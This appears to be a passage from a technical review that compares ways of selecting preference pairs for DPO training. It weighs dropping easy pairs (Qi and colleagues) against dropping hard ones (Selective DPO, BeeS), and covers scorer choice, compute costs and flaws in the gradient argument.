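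Even if the models ranked the pairs identically, their different cut-offs would make about 18% of the pairs in this dataset, or roughly 1,200, hard for the 3B model and easy for the 14B model. A developer who used only the 3B model's ranking could still keep those pairs, but one who also used its cut-off would discard them. The 3B ordering was slightly worse for the 7B trainee in an experiment that changed the order of the pairs, so the models' rankings probably differ somewhat too.

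### Scorers that have already seen the pairs

A scorer's margins are misleading on pairs it has trained on. DPO pushes up the margin of every pair in its training data, whether or not the label is right. Deng and colleagues found that models quickly learn even the pairs with the most negative margins, so a little training on a mislabelled pair can make it look easy. A rule that drops hard pairs would then keep the mislabelled pair, while one that selects for difficulty would leave it out.

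Validation loss avoids this problem by using only held-out pairs. The problem slightly affects Deng and colleagues' method, because their scorer also rates the 2,000 pairs it trained on. These are only 3% of UltraFeedback, but training raises their margins, and the method keeps the 6,000 pairs with the highest margins. Up to a third of the selected pairs could therefore be there because the scorer trained on them. Leaving the 2,000 pairs out of the ranking would remove this risk with little downside.

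This risk is greater for Zhang and colleagues, because they train their scorer for one epoch on all the pairs it will score. In a trial on 5,000 pairs, they compared each pair's margin with its influence, an estimate of how training on the pair affects the loss on validation pairs. For a 1B Llama model, the correlation was 0.67 early in training but 0.06 after five epochs.

The scorer could show such a decline because it has memorized the pairs, although Zhang and colleagues don't attribute the decline to memorization. Another possible cause is the influence formula, whose value shrinks towards zero on any pair with a large margin. Repeating the comparison on pairs the scorer had never seen would help separate the two explanations. Whatever the cause, the result is a reason to stop training a scorer early.

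Qi and colleagues name their scorers but not the preference data used to train them, so whether the scores are contaminated is unclear. Their usual Llama 3 scorer comes from RLHFlow, an open-source project that also produced one of the four datasets they scored. According to Deng and colleagues, this kind of scorer is usually trained on prompts from UltraFeedback, with new responses sampled from the model itself. If the Llama 3 scorer was trained this way, its training data would have included UltraFeedback's prompts but not its response pairs. That would be milder contamination, since the margin depends on the responses.

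### What scoring costs

The methods' computation can be roughly compared by counting forward passes, with a backward pass counting as about two. For each pair, DPO runs the trainee forwards and backwards over both responses and the reference model forwards over both, which is equivalent to about eight forward passes. Scoring a pair by its margin takes four, so scoring a dataset with models of the trainee's size should take about half as much computation as one epoch of DPO.

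This fits the Skywork timings from Qi and colleagues, which imply about 70 minutes for scoring, compared with 126 minutes for training on every pair. The table applies the same count to the other methods, assuming an 8B trainee and a dataset the size of UltraFeedback. The results are in units of one epoch of DPO on all the pairs and exclude the trainee's own training.

| Method | Training the scorers | Scoring the pairs | Total |
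|---|---|---|---|
| Margin from a warmed-up 3B model (Deng and colleagues) | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Margin from a ready-made 8B model (Qi and colleagues) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Margin and loss difference (Zhang and colleagues) | 1 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Validation loss from six copies of the trainee (Gao and colleagues) | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Gao and colleagues estimate that reproducing their method on a 7B model takes about 8 hours of H100 time, or one hour on a machine with eight H100s. That is practical for a single model of this size, but the total grows with each additional model trained. Actual times depend on the hardware and on how efficiently the code batches the pairs.

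The scores used by Zhang and colleagues are quick to compute only compared with exact influence, which requires gradients. For 5,000 pairs and a 1B model, their scores took about 5 minutes on one H100, while exact influence took about 10 hours. At the same speed per pair, exact influence for their full dataset would take about 75 hours with the 1B model. For an 8B Llama model, their scores took 2 hours and 14 minutes on the full dataset. These times exclude training the two scorers, one on the training pairs and the other on a validation set. Including this training, the whole procedure involves about a quarter more training than two ordinary epochs on every pair, so any benefit has to come from a better model.

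Reusing the selected pairs for several trainees saves more time. In the example from Qi and colleagues, each further trainee would need only about 13 minutes of training on the selected tenth. Five trainees would take about 135 minutes in total, including 70 minutes of scoring, compared with 630 minutes on the full dataset. But training on a random tenth would be just as fast and need no scoring. For a single trainee, the 70 minutes of scoring are worthwhile only if the selected pairs produce a sufficiently better model than random ones.

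### Which scorer to use

The safest choice is to score each pair with a copy of the trainee that did not train on it when the trainee is small or the final model matters more than the cost of training. This is also the best choice when the rule selects a small share of pairs from one end of the difficulty ranking, where scorers disagree most.

When the model being trained is large, a smaller model from the same family can reasonably score the pairs in its place. The developer should use the smaller model only to rank the pairs by difficulty, and choose the cut-off by training the large model on two or three different fractions of the ranked data. To keep memorization from affecting the scores, the developer could split the data in half, train one small scorer on each half, and have each scorer rate the half it wasn't trained on. With 3B scorers and an 8B trainee, training the scorers would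 take about as much compute as 0.4 epochs of training the 8B model.

A ready-made scorer from another model family is defensible for a first pass over a very large dataset, or when many trainees will share the scores. Its training data should be public so that the developer can remove any pairs it was trained on. Before relying on it, the developer can score one or two thousand pairs with both this model and a warmed-up copy of the trainee, then count how many pairs the planned selection rule would choose with both sets of scores. If the overlap is close to chance, the ready-made model's scores are a poor guide to which pairs are difficult for the trainee.

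Exact influence is too slow for routine selection, but it can serve as a check on cheaper scores in a small model.

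## Dropping the pairs the model already ranks correctly

If a model already ranks the two responses in a pair as the label does, and by a wide margin, more training on that pair should change the model very little. A developer should therefore be able to drop these easy pairs and lose almost nothing. Qi and colleagues argue for this approach. They derive their selection rule from the gradient of the DPO loss and test it on four datasets, keeping the hardest tenth of each.

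### The weight on each pair

A training step moves the model's parameters against the gradient of the loss. For a single pair, the slope of the loss with respect to the margin is $-\sigma(-m)$. The margin is beta times a difference of log-ratios, in which only the trained model's log-probabilities change with the parameters $\theta$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\,\delta\big]$$

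Here $\delta$ is again the chosen response's log-probability under the trained model minus the rejected one's, so a small step in parameter space along the direction in brackets increases the chosen response's lead. The factor in front, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, is the pair's weight. Since $\beta$ is the same for every pair, the weights differ only through $\sigma(-m)$, which lies between 0 and 1 and is the probability that the label is wrong according to the model's implicit rewards.

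These are the weights for the three invented pairs from earlier, with beta at 0.1:

| Pair | Margin | Factor $\sigma(-m)$ | Weight $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.119 | 0.0119 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.0475 |
| C | −2.5 | 0.924 | 0.0924 |

Pair B has four times the weight of pair A, and pair C has nearly eight times. If the margin on pair A grew to 5, its factor would fall to 0.007 and the pair would have almost no effect on the model. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) gives the slope of the factor as $-\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$, which is negative everywhere, so the factor always falls as the margin rises and has no peak.

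The same decline appears in real training runs. In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) tracked the factor while training Llama 3 8B on the Anthropic HH dialogues. It stayed fairly high early in the run, fell as the margins grew, then levelled off. So a model in training does gradually stop responding to the pairs it has learned. For selection, it matters when this happens and to which model.

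### What counts as learned depends on beta

Pair A's log-ratio difference of 20 makes a margin of 2.0 at a beta of 0.1, but only 0.2 at 0.01.

| Pair | Log-ratio difference | Factor at beta 0.1 | Factor at beta 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.119 | 0.450 |
| B | 1 | 0.475 | 0.498 |
| C | −25 | 0.924 | 0.562 |

With the higher beta, pair A has lost three-quarters of the factor of 0.5 that every pair starts with. With the lower beta it has lost a tenth. Pair C outweighs pair A by a factor of 7.8 in one case and 1.25 in the other. A developer who trains at 0.01, as Gao and colleagues do, therefore has little reason to treat these three pairs differently on account of their gradients. (A model trained at a low beta usually moves further from its reference, so its log-ratios would grow larger than these and restore some of the difference.)

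Beta also multiplies the whole gradient. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, measured the first gradients of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model at four betas between 0.0005 and 0.01. The gradients divided by beta agreed to within about 2%, as expected if every pair starts with a weight of exactly $\beta/2$. So at a low beta, the weight on a pair starts smaller but shrinks more slowly as the log-ratios move apart. With plain gradient descent, the smaller starting weight acts like a lower learning rate. Adaptive optimizers such as AdamW rescale their updates, which offsets much of this effect.

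Kruzhilov treats training on a pair as effectively finished when the weight falls below a tolerance $\tau$. Solving $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta) = \tau$ gives the log-ratio difference at which that happens:

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

In the Qwen runs the tolerance $\tau$ was about 0.0006, so a pair stops affecting the model at a difference of about 51 when beta is 0.1, and about 275 when beta is 0.01. If beta is below twice the tolerance, the weight is too small from the first step, so the model hardly changes. The tolerance depends on the learning rate, the noise in the gradients and the length of training, so these numbers apply only to similar runs.

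A pair's weight can also become low long before the model has learned what it could from that pair. Qu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback with ordinary DPO at several betas. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 19.2% at a beta of 0.01, 10.4% at 0.05, 8.7% at 0.1 and 6.6% at 0.8, compared with 6.8% before preference training. They found that the weighting factor falls faster at a larger beta. Their own method adjusts beta during training, lowering it when the average margin in a batch rises above a target. With this method and a starting beta of 0.1, the model reached 19.1% on the same data. Evidently it could have learned much more from those pairs than it did with beta fixed at 0.1.

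The right cut-off for "learned" also varies with the dataset. *ξ-DPO* (2026) reduces the weight of pairs whose gap exceeds a threshold. A very high threshold sharply degraded a model trained on data with small gaps and made it generate repetitive text, while a lower one weakened a model trained on data with large gaps.

### Keeping the hardest tenth

Qi and colleagues' rule, first published in August 2025, keeps either the pairs with margins below a fixed threshold or a chosen share of the pairs with the lowest margins. In the main experiments, they score the pairs with the Llama 3 model described earlier and keep the 10% with the lowest margins. They use DPO to train Tulu 3 SFT, an 8B Llama 3.1 model with instruction tuning but no preference training. Their reward models start from the same small Gemma 2 model as in the comparison of scorers.

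The four datasets are SHP, Skywork, UltraFeedback and 100,000 synthetic pairs from RLHFlow. Qi and colleagues compare their selection with the full dataset, a random tenth, and a tenth chosen by each of three other methods. Two of these methods, ZIP and DiverseEvol, were designed for instruction-tuning data. ZIP selects text that compresses poorly, on the theory that it holds more varied content. DiverseEvol repeatedly adds the examples least like those it has already chosen. The third is the method of Gao and colleagues, which Qi and colleagues call "SDPO".

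The table gives the DPO results on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the judge. Each cell lists the length-controlled win rate, then the raw win rate. Before training, the model scored 2.57 and 2.16.

| Dataset | Hardest tenth | Random tenth | All pairs | SDPO tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.92 / 16.74 | 16.58 / 15.49 | 17.84 / 16.52 | 16.58 / 15.96 |
| Skywork | 20.56 / 19.38 | 19.60 / 18.57 | 18.13 / 17.54 | 17.46 / 18.56 |
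| UltraFeedback | 18.41 / 19.52 | 17.53 / 17.49 | 18.44 / 16.82 | 16.69 / 15.74 |
| RLHFlow | 19.85 / 19.44 | 18.57 / 18.13 | 18.74 / 17.93 | 18.09 / 17.83 |

The win rate must be measured against the benchmark's usual opponent, although Qi and colleagues at one point describe it as a comparison with the model trained on all pairs. If that were so, that model would be compared with itself and score about 50%, but it scores 16% to 19%.

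The hardest tenth of the pairs beats the full dataset in seven of the eight comparisons. This only partly supports dropping easy pairs, because a random tenth also beats the full dataset in four of the eight, including both on Skywork. The raw win rate on Skywork is 19.38% with the hardest tenth, 18.57% with a random tenth and 17.54% with all the pairs. More than half of the hardest tenth's advantage over the full dataset there comes from training on less data, whichever pairs are in it. The training settings may have suited a short run better than a long one.

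The comparison with random pairs is a fairer test of the rule. The hardest tenth beats random pairs in all eight comparisons, by an average of 1.1 points with length control and 1.35 without. One point on AlpacaEval 2 is about eight prompts, and the sampling error on a win rate near 19% is about 1.4 points, so no single dataset is conclusive. Agreement across four datasets is stronger evidence, although all four experiments trained the same model and used the same scorer and test prompts.

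Response length accounts for some of the gains. On UltraFeedback, training on the hardest tenth of pairs beats training on the full dataset by 2.7 points in raw win rate, but trails it by 0.03 points after controlling for length. Its lead over training on random pairs falls from 2.0 points to 0.9.

Other experiments support the opposite rule. Deng and colleagues found that training on the lowest-margin pairs produced poor models, while training on the highest-margin pairs beat random selection, as described earlier. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues call the existing findings on difficulty contradictory.

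### Reward models and the size of the selection

The reward-model results are weaker evidence that a tenth of the data can replace the full dataset. The table shows RewardBench accuracy overall and on the reasoning group.

| Dataset | Total: hardest tenth | Total: random tenth | Total: all pairs | Reasoning: hardest tenth | Reasoning: random tenth | Reasoning: all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
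| SHP | 0.7056 | 0.6882 | 0.7008 | 0.5531 | 0.5592 | 0.5624 |
| Skywork | 0.7588 | 0.7189 | 0.7812 | 0.6138 | 0.6339 | 0.8350 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.7327 | 0.7018 | 0.7391 | 0.6904 | 0.6886 | 0.7056 |
| RLHFlow | 0.7524 | 0.7392 | 0.7562 | 0.6985 | 0.7558 | 0.7723 |

The hardest tenth again beats a random tenth in total accuracy on every dataset, but it beats the full data only on SHP. Another experiment, on Anthropic's human-labelled dialogues, has the same pattern, with 0.7052 for the hardest tenth, 0.6798 for a random tenth and 0.7108 for all the pairs. On the RLHFlow data, ZIP scores 0.7614, higher than both the hardest tenth and the full dataset.

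Qi and colleagues write that their reward models surpass full-data training in over 67.5% of cases, but their results for the four main datasets don't support this. Training on the hardest tenth of pairs beats full-data training in 11 of 20 comparisons (55%) when each RewardBench group and the total are counted separately, and in 10 of 16 (62.5%) when the totals are left out.

The hardest tenth is weakest on reasoning, where it scores below the full dataset all four times. The largest drop is on Skywork, but a random tenth drops nearly as far there, so about nine-tenths of the loss comes from having fewer pairs. The RLHFlow result is stronger evidence against the rule. A random tenth loses less than 0.02 on reasoning there, while the hardest tenth loses more than 0.07, so most of the loss comes from which pairs the rule keeps. One possible cause is that the scorer easily ranks pairs with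 one right and one wrong answer, so the rule discards them. Counting the reasoning pairs in the selection would test this.

Qi and colleagues also varied the share they kept, training reward models on SHP only:

| Share of SHP kept, hardest first | RewardBench total |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6283 |
| 10% | 0.7056 |
| 15% | 0.7106 |
| 20% | 0.7081 |
| 30% | 0.6978 |
| 50% | 0.6992 |
| 100% | 0.7008 |

They recommend keeping 10–15% of the pairs. But the scores differ by no more than 0.013 from 10% upwards, so the choice within that range matters little on this dataset. They give no equivalent figures for DPO. The advantage of a small selection here is mostly that training takes less compute.

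The hardest 5% of SHP trained a model that scored 0.6283, well below the 0.6882 from a random tenth. This result is harder to reconcile with their theory, because if the lowest margins identified the most useful pairs, the hardest 5% should be especially valuable for its size. A shortage of data probably doesn't explain the low score, since 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs and the hardest tenth of Skywork, with only 7,700, trained a reward model that scored 0.7588. A random 5% of SHP would be the proper comparison, but adding the next-hardest 5% raised the score to 0.7056, which suggests that the hardest 5% contains many harmful pairs and that slightly easier ones make up for them.

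### The comparison with the opposite rule

SDPO, Gao and colleagues' method, keeps easy pairs. With length control, it does worse than random selection on three datasets and ties with it on SHP. Qi and colleagues take this as evidence that targeting difficult pairs works better.

The comparison used only a tenth of the data for Gao and colleagues' method, though, to match the other methods. Gao and colleagues kept the easiest 50% of UltraFeedback and the easiest 60% of the smaller Argilla set, and they warn that keeping a very low percentage leaves only the simplest examples and gives worse results. A 10% selection therefore tests their method well outside the range they recommend.

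It is also unclear which method Qi and colleagues ran. They describe SDPO as choosing pairs with a large policy margin and low reward-model uncertainty, but the original method ranks pairs by validation loss and needs no reward model. However, their comparison of resource use mentions repeated model training, which fits the original better. If SDPO did select the easiest tenth of pairs, its results are modest evidence that the very easiest pairs are less useful for training than a random sample, though Deng and colleagues found the reverse on UltraFeedback. Whichever method was run, the results provide little evidence about keeping the easier half.

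### Problems with the gradient argument

Qi and colleagues justify their rule by looking for the margin at which the factor $\sigma(-m)$ is largest. They write that the maximum is 1/2, at a margin of zero. This is wrong, because the factor approaches 1 for very negative margins, as they state two equations later.

They deal with this by setting aside negative margins as undesirable cases in which the preference is inverted. Among the remaining pairs, a margin near zero does give the largest factor. But their algorithm never removes the negative margins. It sorts pairs by signed margin from lowest to highest, so the first pairs it keeps are the ones the derivation excludes. A footnote confirms that they mean the numerical value of the gap, not its absolute size.

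Their second argument is about uncertainty. If $p = \sigma(m)$ is the probability that the label is right, the entropy $-p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$ is largest when $p$ is one half, and they take high entropy to mean that a pair is informative. For the three example pairs this gives a different ranking from the gradient:

| Pair | Margin | Gradient factor | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.119 | 0.365 |
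| B | 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.692 |
| C | −2.5 | 0.924 | 0.269 |

Pair B is better than pair A by both arguments. Pair C is the best of the three by its gradient but the worst by its entropy, because the scorer assigns a high probability to the label being wrong. A rule based on entropy would keep the pairs closest to zero on either side. Qi and colleagues present the two arguments as supporting each other, but their algorithm follows only the gradient argument.

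The conflict could affect nearly everything they selected. If the scorer misranks more than a tenth of a dataset, the hardest tenth consists entirely of misranked pairs. This is quite plausible, since Djuhera and colleagues found that a reward model disagreed with 20–30% of the labels in four open datasets. A rule that dropped only the correctly ranked pairs would then keep 20–30% of the data, two or three times as much as the selections in the main experiments. On SHP, reward models trained on the 20% or 30% that was kept were about as good as those trained on the full dataset.

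The loss they differentiate also mistakenly multiplies the implicit reward gap by beta, which the gap already includes. This makes the weights more uniform but doesn't change the order of the pairs, so it doesn't affect the selection.

Even with the algebra corrected, a large factor doesn't guarantee a large gradient, because the gradient also depends on the size of the bracket, which changes during training. In an ordinary DPO run, Qu and colleagues recorded an average gradient norm of 29.9 over the first 83 steps and 90.3 over the rest. Meanwhile the average of $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$, which is largest at a margin of zero, fell from 0.2499 to 0.2372. This corresponds to a drop in the typical factor from nearly 0.5 to about 0.39. These are averages over batches, so they don't show how individual pairs compare, but they show the factor alone is a poor guide to how strongly the model is being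 updated.

A large gradient also doesn't necessarily improve the model. The bracket increases the difference between two log-probabilities, which can happen even when both responses become less likely. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic HH. The chosen responses lost 11.90 in log-probability and the rejected ones lost 26.35, so the difference grew by 14.45. Unrelated responses lost 27.55. When they weakened the push against rejected responses that were already improbable, the difference grew by only about 8.5 to 8.9, but the chosen responses gained slightly over 1 and unrelated responses lost less than 4. The modified models also did better in direct comparisons of their answers.

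A wrong label makes the problem worse. Suppose the label on pair C is reversed. The correct label would give a margin of +2.5 and a factor of 0.076, but the reversed label gives a factor of 0.924, so the pair pushes the model about twelve times as hard, in the wrong direction. In general, the ratio is $e^{|m|}$ for a pair that the scorer ranks correctly but the label reverses. Taking the lowest margins first therefore selects the pairs on which a labelling error would do the most damage.

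### Easy for the scorer, new to the trainee

The largest gap in the argument is that it confuses the scorer, which has had preference training, with the trainee, which has not. At the trainee's first step every implicit margin is zero, so pairs A, B and C all have a factor of 0.5. The factor of 0.119 for pair A would apply only if the scorer itself continued training on that pair. The trainee in these experiments started with a win rate below 3% and had nearly everything still to learn.

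*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) also notes that a pair's factor at the first update is one half, however far apart the external ratings of its two responses are. Training in that work proceeds in rounds, each using the current model as its new reference. This resets the implicit margins to zero, so a pair that the model learned in one round begins the next with its full weight.

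The scorer's margins could still predict which pairs the trainee will learn quickly. To estimate roughly how much this helps the argument, suppose the trainee's margins move linearly from zero to the scorer's values over one epoch, and each pair appears once, at a random time. The expected factor is then the change in the loss divided by the margin, $(\log 2 + \log\sigma(m))/m$.

| Pair | Factor for the scorer | Factor at the trainee's first step | Expected factor over the epoch |
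|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.119 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.475 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.924 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Pair C's advantage over pair A shrinks from nearly eightfold to less than threefold. With the same log-ratios and a beta of 0.01, the expected factors would be 0.475 for A and 0.531 for C, which are too close to justify discarding either. Real margins don't change linearly, and the model may well learn an easy pair early in the epoch. But if the model trains on the pair before then, it still gets a substantial update.

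Redundancy is a reasonable argument for removing one easy pair, or a random share of them, but not for removing them all. If a scorer has never seen a pair and still ranks it correctly by a wide margin, it must have learned the relevant preference elsewhere. The trainee could do the same, but only if it has other pairs to learn from. Suppose the chosen answer is the more concise one in 5,000 easy pairs. Any one of them could be removed without loss, because the other 4,999 show the same preference. If a rule removes them all, the trainee has nowhere to learn that preference, and the few hard pairs that remain on the subject may be ones where the labeller preferred the longer answer. Removing a random share of the easy pairs would save most of the same computation and keep the preference in the data.

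*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) offers a more careful version of the claim. It scores a pair by how far the model's implicit margin still is from a target, and takes that target from an external reward model:

$$\text{alignment potential} = |\text{external margin}| - |\text{implicit margin}|$$

Suppose the external margins of pairs A and B are 5 and 0.5, on a comparable scale. Pair A has 3.0 left to gain and pair B has only 0.4, so pair A is more useful despite its larger implicit margin. Because the score uses absolute values, pair C's implicit margin of −2.5 lowers its score as much as +2.5 would, whereas the rule of Qi and colleagues ranks pair C first. The score also depends on which model's implicit margin is used. For a DPO trainee at its first step, the implicit margin is zero, so the score reduces to the external margin and favours pairs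 with a clear winner.

The claim is much stronger for a developer who skips pairs during training, because the margins then come from the model being trained, with the beta and reference model actually in use. A pair whose factor has fallen to 0.02 has 4% of the influence it started with, so leaving it out of the next update should make little difference. The same holds when a developer resumes an earlier DPO run with its original reference model, because the model that scores the pairs is then the model being trained. Some methods already choose pairs during training. *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), for example, selects them from each batch according to the model's current state.

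The gradient argument implies that dropping these pairs should save compute but not improve the model much, because pairs with almost no influence can't have been doing much harm. The improvements that Qi and colleagues report over full-data training must therefore have some other cause. Training on a random tenth of the data also works well, which suggests that the shorter training run is part of that cause.

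Skipping pairs also saves only a limited amount of computation. Finding a pair's current margin still takes about half the computation of an ordinary DPO update. Storing the reference model's log-probabilities in advance reduces that computation for pairs the model will see more than once. In a single epoch at a low beta, few pairs may reach a low enough weight to be worth skipping. A skipped pair also needs checking again later, since its margin can fall while the model trains on other pairs.

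## Dropping the hardest pairs

The opposite rule keeps the easy pairs and discards the hard ones. Its best-known version is Selective DPO, which Gao and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025. They argue that even a correctly labelled pair can do harm if the model being trained isn't capable enough to learn from it. Deng and colleagues arrive at a similar rule, but they attribute the problem to noisy labels and argue that pairs with large margins help counter the noise.

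### Selective DPO

The developer first ranks the pairs by validation loss, using the six scorers described earlier. The developer then keeps only the easiest pairs, a fixed share of the total, and trains the starting model on them from easiest to hardest with ordinary DPO.

The DPO loss is unchanged, so the main new setting is the share of pairs to keep. Gao and colleagues keep half of UltraFeedback-binarized and suggest tuning the share with an outside evaluator such as AlpacaEval 2. The table gives their main results on that dataset. WPO, the strongest rival method they tested, keeps every pair but reweights them.

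| Model | Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 8.4 | 6.2 | 1.3 |
| | DPO, all pairs | 15.1 | 12.5 | 10.4 |
| | WPO, all pairs | 24.4 | 23.7 | 16.7 |
| | Selective DPO | 27.1 | 28.9 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 6.2 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| | DPO, all pairs | 18.2 | 15.5 | 15.9 |
| | WPO, all pairs | 23.1 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
| | Selective DPO | 24.9 | 25.3 | 24.1 |

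Selective DPO's length-controlled win rate is 12.0 points higher than ordinary DPO's on Mistral and 6.7 points higher on Llama. Each win rate has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so chance in the choice of prompts can't explain these gains. The lead over WPO is much smaller, at 2.7 points on Mistral and 1.8 on Llama.

Gao and colleagues tuned the learning rate for Selective DPO but took the scores for ordinary DPO from an earlier paper instead of training those models themselves, so part of the difference in scores may come from the training set-up. The set-up certainly matters for Llama. When they trained it with LoRA instead of updating all its weights, Selective DPO scored 21.1% with length control, only 2.9 points above the earlier paper's DPO score. Mistral still scored 25.4% with LoRA.

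### Leaving pairs out or putting them in order

Selective DPO both removes the hard pairs and sorts the rest, so either change could be responsible for the gains. Gao and colleagues separated the two in an experiment with Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. All four models could follow instructions but had no preference training. Each trained for one epoch on UltraFeedback-binarized and, separately, on Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, in three ways:

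- on all the pairs in random order, which is ordinary DPO;
- on all the pairs from easiest to hardest;
- on the easy pairs alone, shuffled (half of UltraFeedback, or 60% of the Argilla set).

They repeated each run with three seeds and tested checkpoints during training. The reward model ArmoRM judged the answers against GPT-4 Turbo's on the AlpacaEval prompts.

Training on the easy pairs produced better models in all eight combinations of model and dataset. In the sorted runs, the win rate fell once training reached the hard pairs. On UltraFeedback, the hard pairs lowered it by an average of 9.4% across the four models. The easy pairs worked about as well shuffled as sorted, so most of the benefit comes from leaving out the hard pairs.

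This is a fairer test than the comparison with borrowed scores, because the runs shared settings and Gao and colleagues chose the learning rate to suit random-order DPO. It also partly addresses the concern that a shorter run is better whatever the data, because a random-order run halfway through UltraFeedback has seen as many pairs as the finished run on the easy half. However, the judge is a reward model, and it may favour some of the same features as the preference data.

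Gao and colleagues then looked for other explanations of the fall, using Mistral-7B and the Argilla set. One possibility was forgetting. If the hard pairs differ in kind from the easy ones, a model trained on them last may lose what it learned earlier. To test this, they put some randomly chosen pairs into every batch of a sorted run, so that the model kept training on easy pairs until the end. The win rate still fell. Raising or lowering the learning rate didn't prevent or delay the fall. Neither did reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs, which helps test whether those pairs are mislabelled.

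Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, ran a similar experiment that included a random selection of the same size, but they measured the difficulty of prompts instead of pairs. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they sampled ten answers from the trainee and scored them with a reward model, counting prompts with a low average score as hard. They then built one pair per prompt from the best and worst of five sampled answers and trained with DPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

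| Training prompts | Tulu 3 8B | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest 30% | 38.9 | 31.4 |
| Random 30% | 33.5 | 27.9 |
| All | 34.4 | 29.2 |

Here a random selection does slightly worse than the full dataset, so the gain must come from which prompts were kept. Sorting all the prompts from easy to hard didn't help Tulu, which scored 33.8%. These results support excluding hard material in general, but a prompt's difficulty differs from a pair's validation loss, because a model can answer a prompt well on average and still rank two of its answers in the wrong order.

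### Whether larger models can use harder pairs

Gao and colleagues argue that hard pairs do harm because they exceed a model's capacity. If so, a larger model should be able to use more of them. To test this, they trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on the Argilla set in easy-to-hard order, with ten runs per size. For each size, they fitted a parabola to win rate against the share of data used and took its peak as the best share. The best shares were 64% for the 3B model, 71% for the 7B and 81% for the 14B, which are the cut-offs mentioned earlier.

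The best shares fall in the order the theory predicts, but the comparison covers only three model sizes. If the best share were unrelated to size, three models would still fall in that order one time in six. Ten runs per size reduce the noise in each estimate but don't add models. One model family and one dataset of 7,000 pairs also can't show whether the trend is general. The fitted parabola is symmetrical, so its peak will be in the wrong place if the win rate climbs quickly and then declines slowly. That would affect the percentages more than their order, and the percentages should not be carried over to other datasets.

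Training Mistral at a lower learning rate did not delay the fall. This counts against the rival explanation that hard pairs begin to hurt larger models later because those models often train at lower learning rates and so progress more slowly.

In other experiments, too, selection mattered less for stronger models. The tenth of UltraFeedback that Deng and colleagues selected, for instance, helped the 7B Qwen 2.5 model far more than the 14B one. But these models started from very different win rates, and neither experiment separates the effect of a model's size from that of how good it already is.

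Xiao and colleagues come closer to doing so. They compared training on the hardest quarter of prompts with training on the same number of easier ones, using two models that were both derived from Llama 3.1 8B but differ in their later training.

| Model | Before training | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, instruction tuning only | 18.1 | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.8 | 34.3 | 34.8 |

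The hard prompts lowered Tulu's score by 5.3 points but barely lowered the Instruct model's. Both models have the same number of parameters, so size can't explain the difference. "Capacity" is therefore better understood as what a model can already do, which depends partly on its size. This means a developer can't choose the best cut-off from a model's parameter count. Two 8B models may need different cut-offs, and one model may need a new cut-off after further training.

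Xiao and colleagues also tried to make the hard prompts useful for training Tulu by replacing the chosen answers with better ones, either the best of 20 samples or answers from a 70B Llama model. Neither replacement improved on the original pairs. The researchers conclude that the obstacle is the model's own limits, not the quality of the chosen answers. But the Llama answers may have failed because Tulu would rarely write them itself, which can make answers hard to learn from.

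### Why noise might favour large margins

Deng and colleagues' reason for keeping easy pairs doesn't depend on capacity. Their method, BeeS, appeared in February 2025, the same month as the first version of Selective DPO. They assume that each pair has a true margin and that the judge labeling it perceives this margin plus random error. A model fitted to such labels will underestimate the true margins, an effect they call parameter shrinkage.

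Noise in the judge's labels shrinks the inferred margin proportionally less when the true margin is large, so training on pairs with large margins should reduce the shrinkage. Suppose the true margin on a group of similar pairs is 2, and the judge's error is +3 half the time and −3 the other half. The judge perceives a margin of 5 or −1, so it picks the better response with probability 0.993 or 0.269, which averages 0.631. A model that fits this average infers a margin of $\log(0.631/0.369)$, or 0.54, about a quarter of the true value. If the true margin is 5, the same errors give an average of 0.940 and an inferred margin of 2.76, more than half the true value.

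However, nobody observes true margins. A developer has to select pairs by an estimated margin, which has its own errors, and will tend to keep pairs whose errors are positive. Deng and colleagues call the result parameter inflation and count it as a benefit because it counteracts the shrinkage. In the example, if a developer could see the judge's perceived margins and kept only pairs with margins above 3, every pair kept from the first group would have a perceived margin of 5, and the fitted model would estimate a margin of 5 when the true margin is 2.

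The argument explains why large margins could help, but not why the two errors would cancel or why a tenth of the data would be the right amount. Deng and colleagues also point out that if the model can rank every selected pair correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its margins without limit, so they consider regularisation or early stopping essential.

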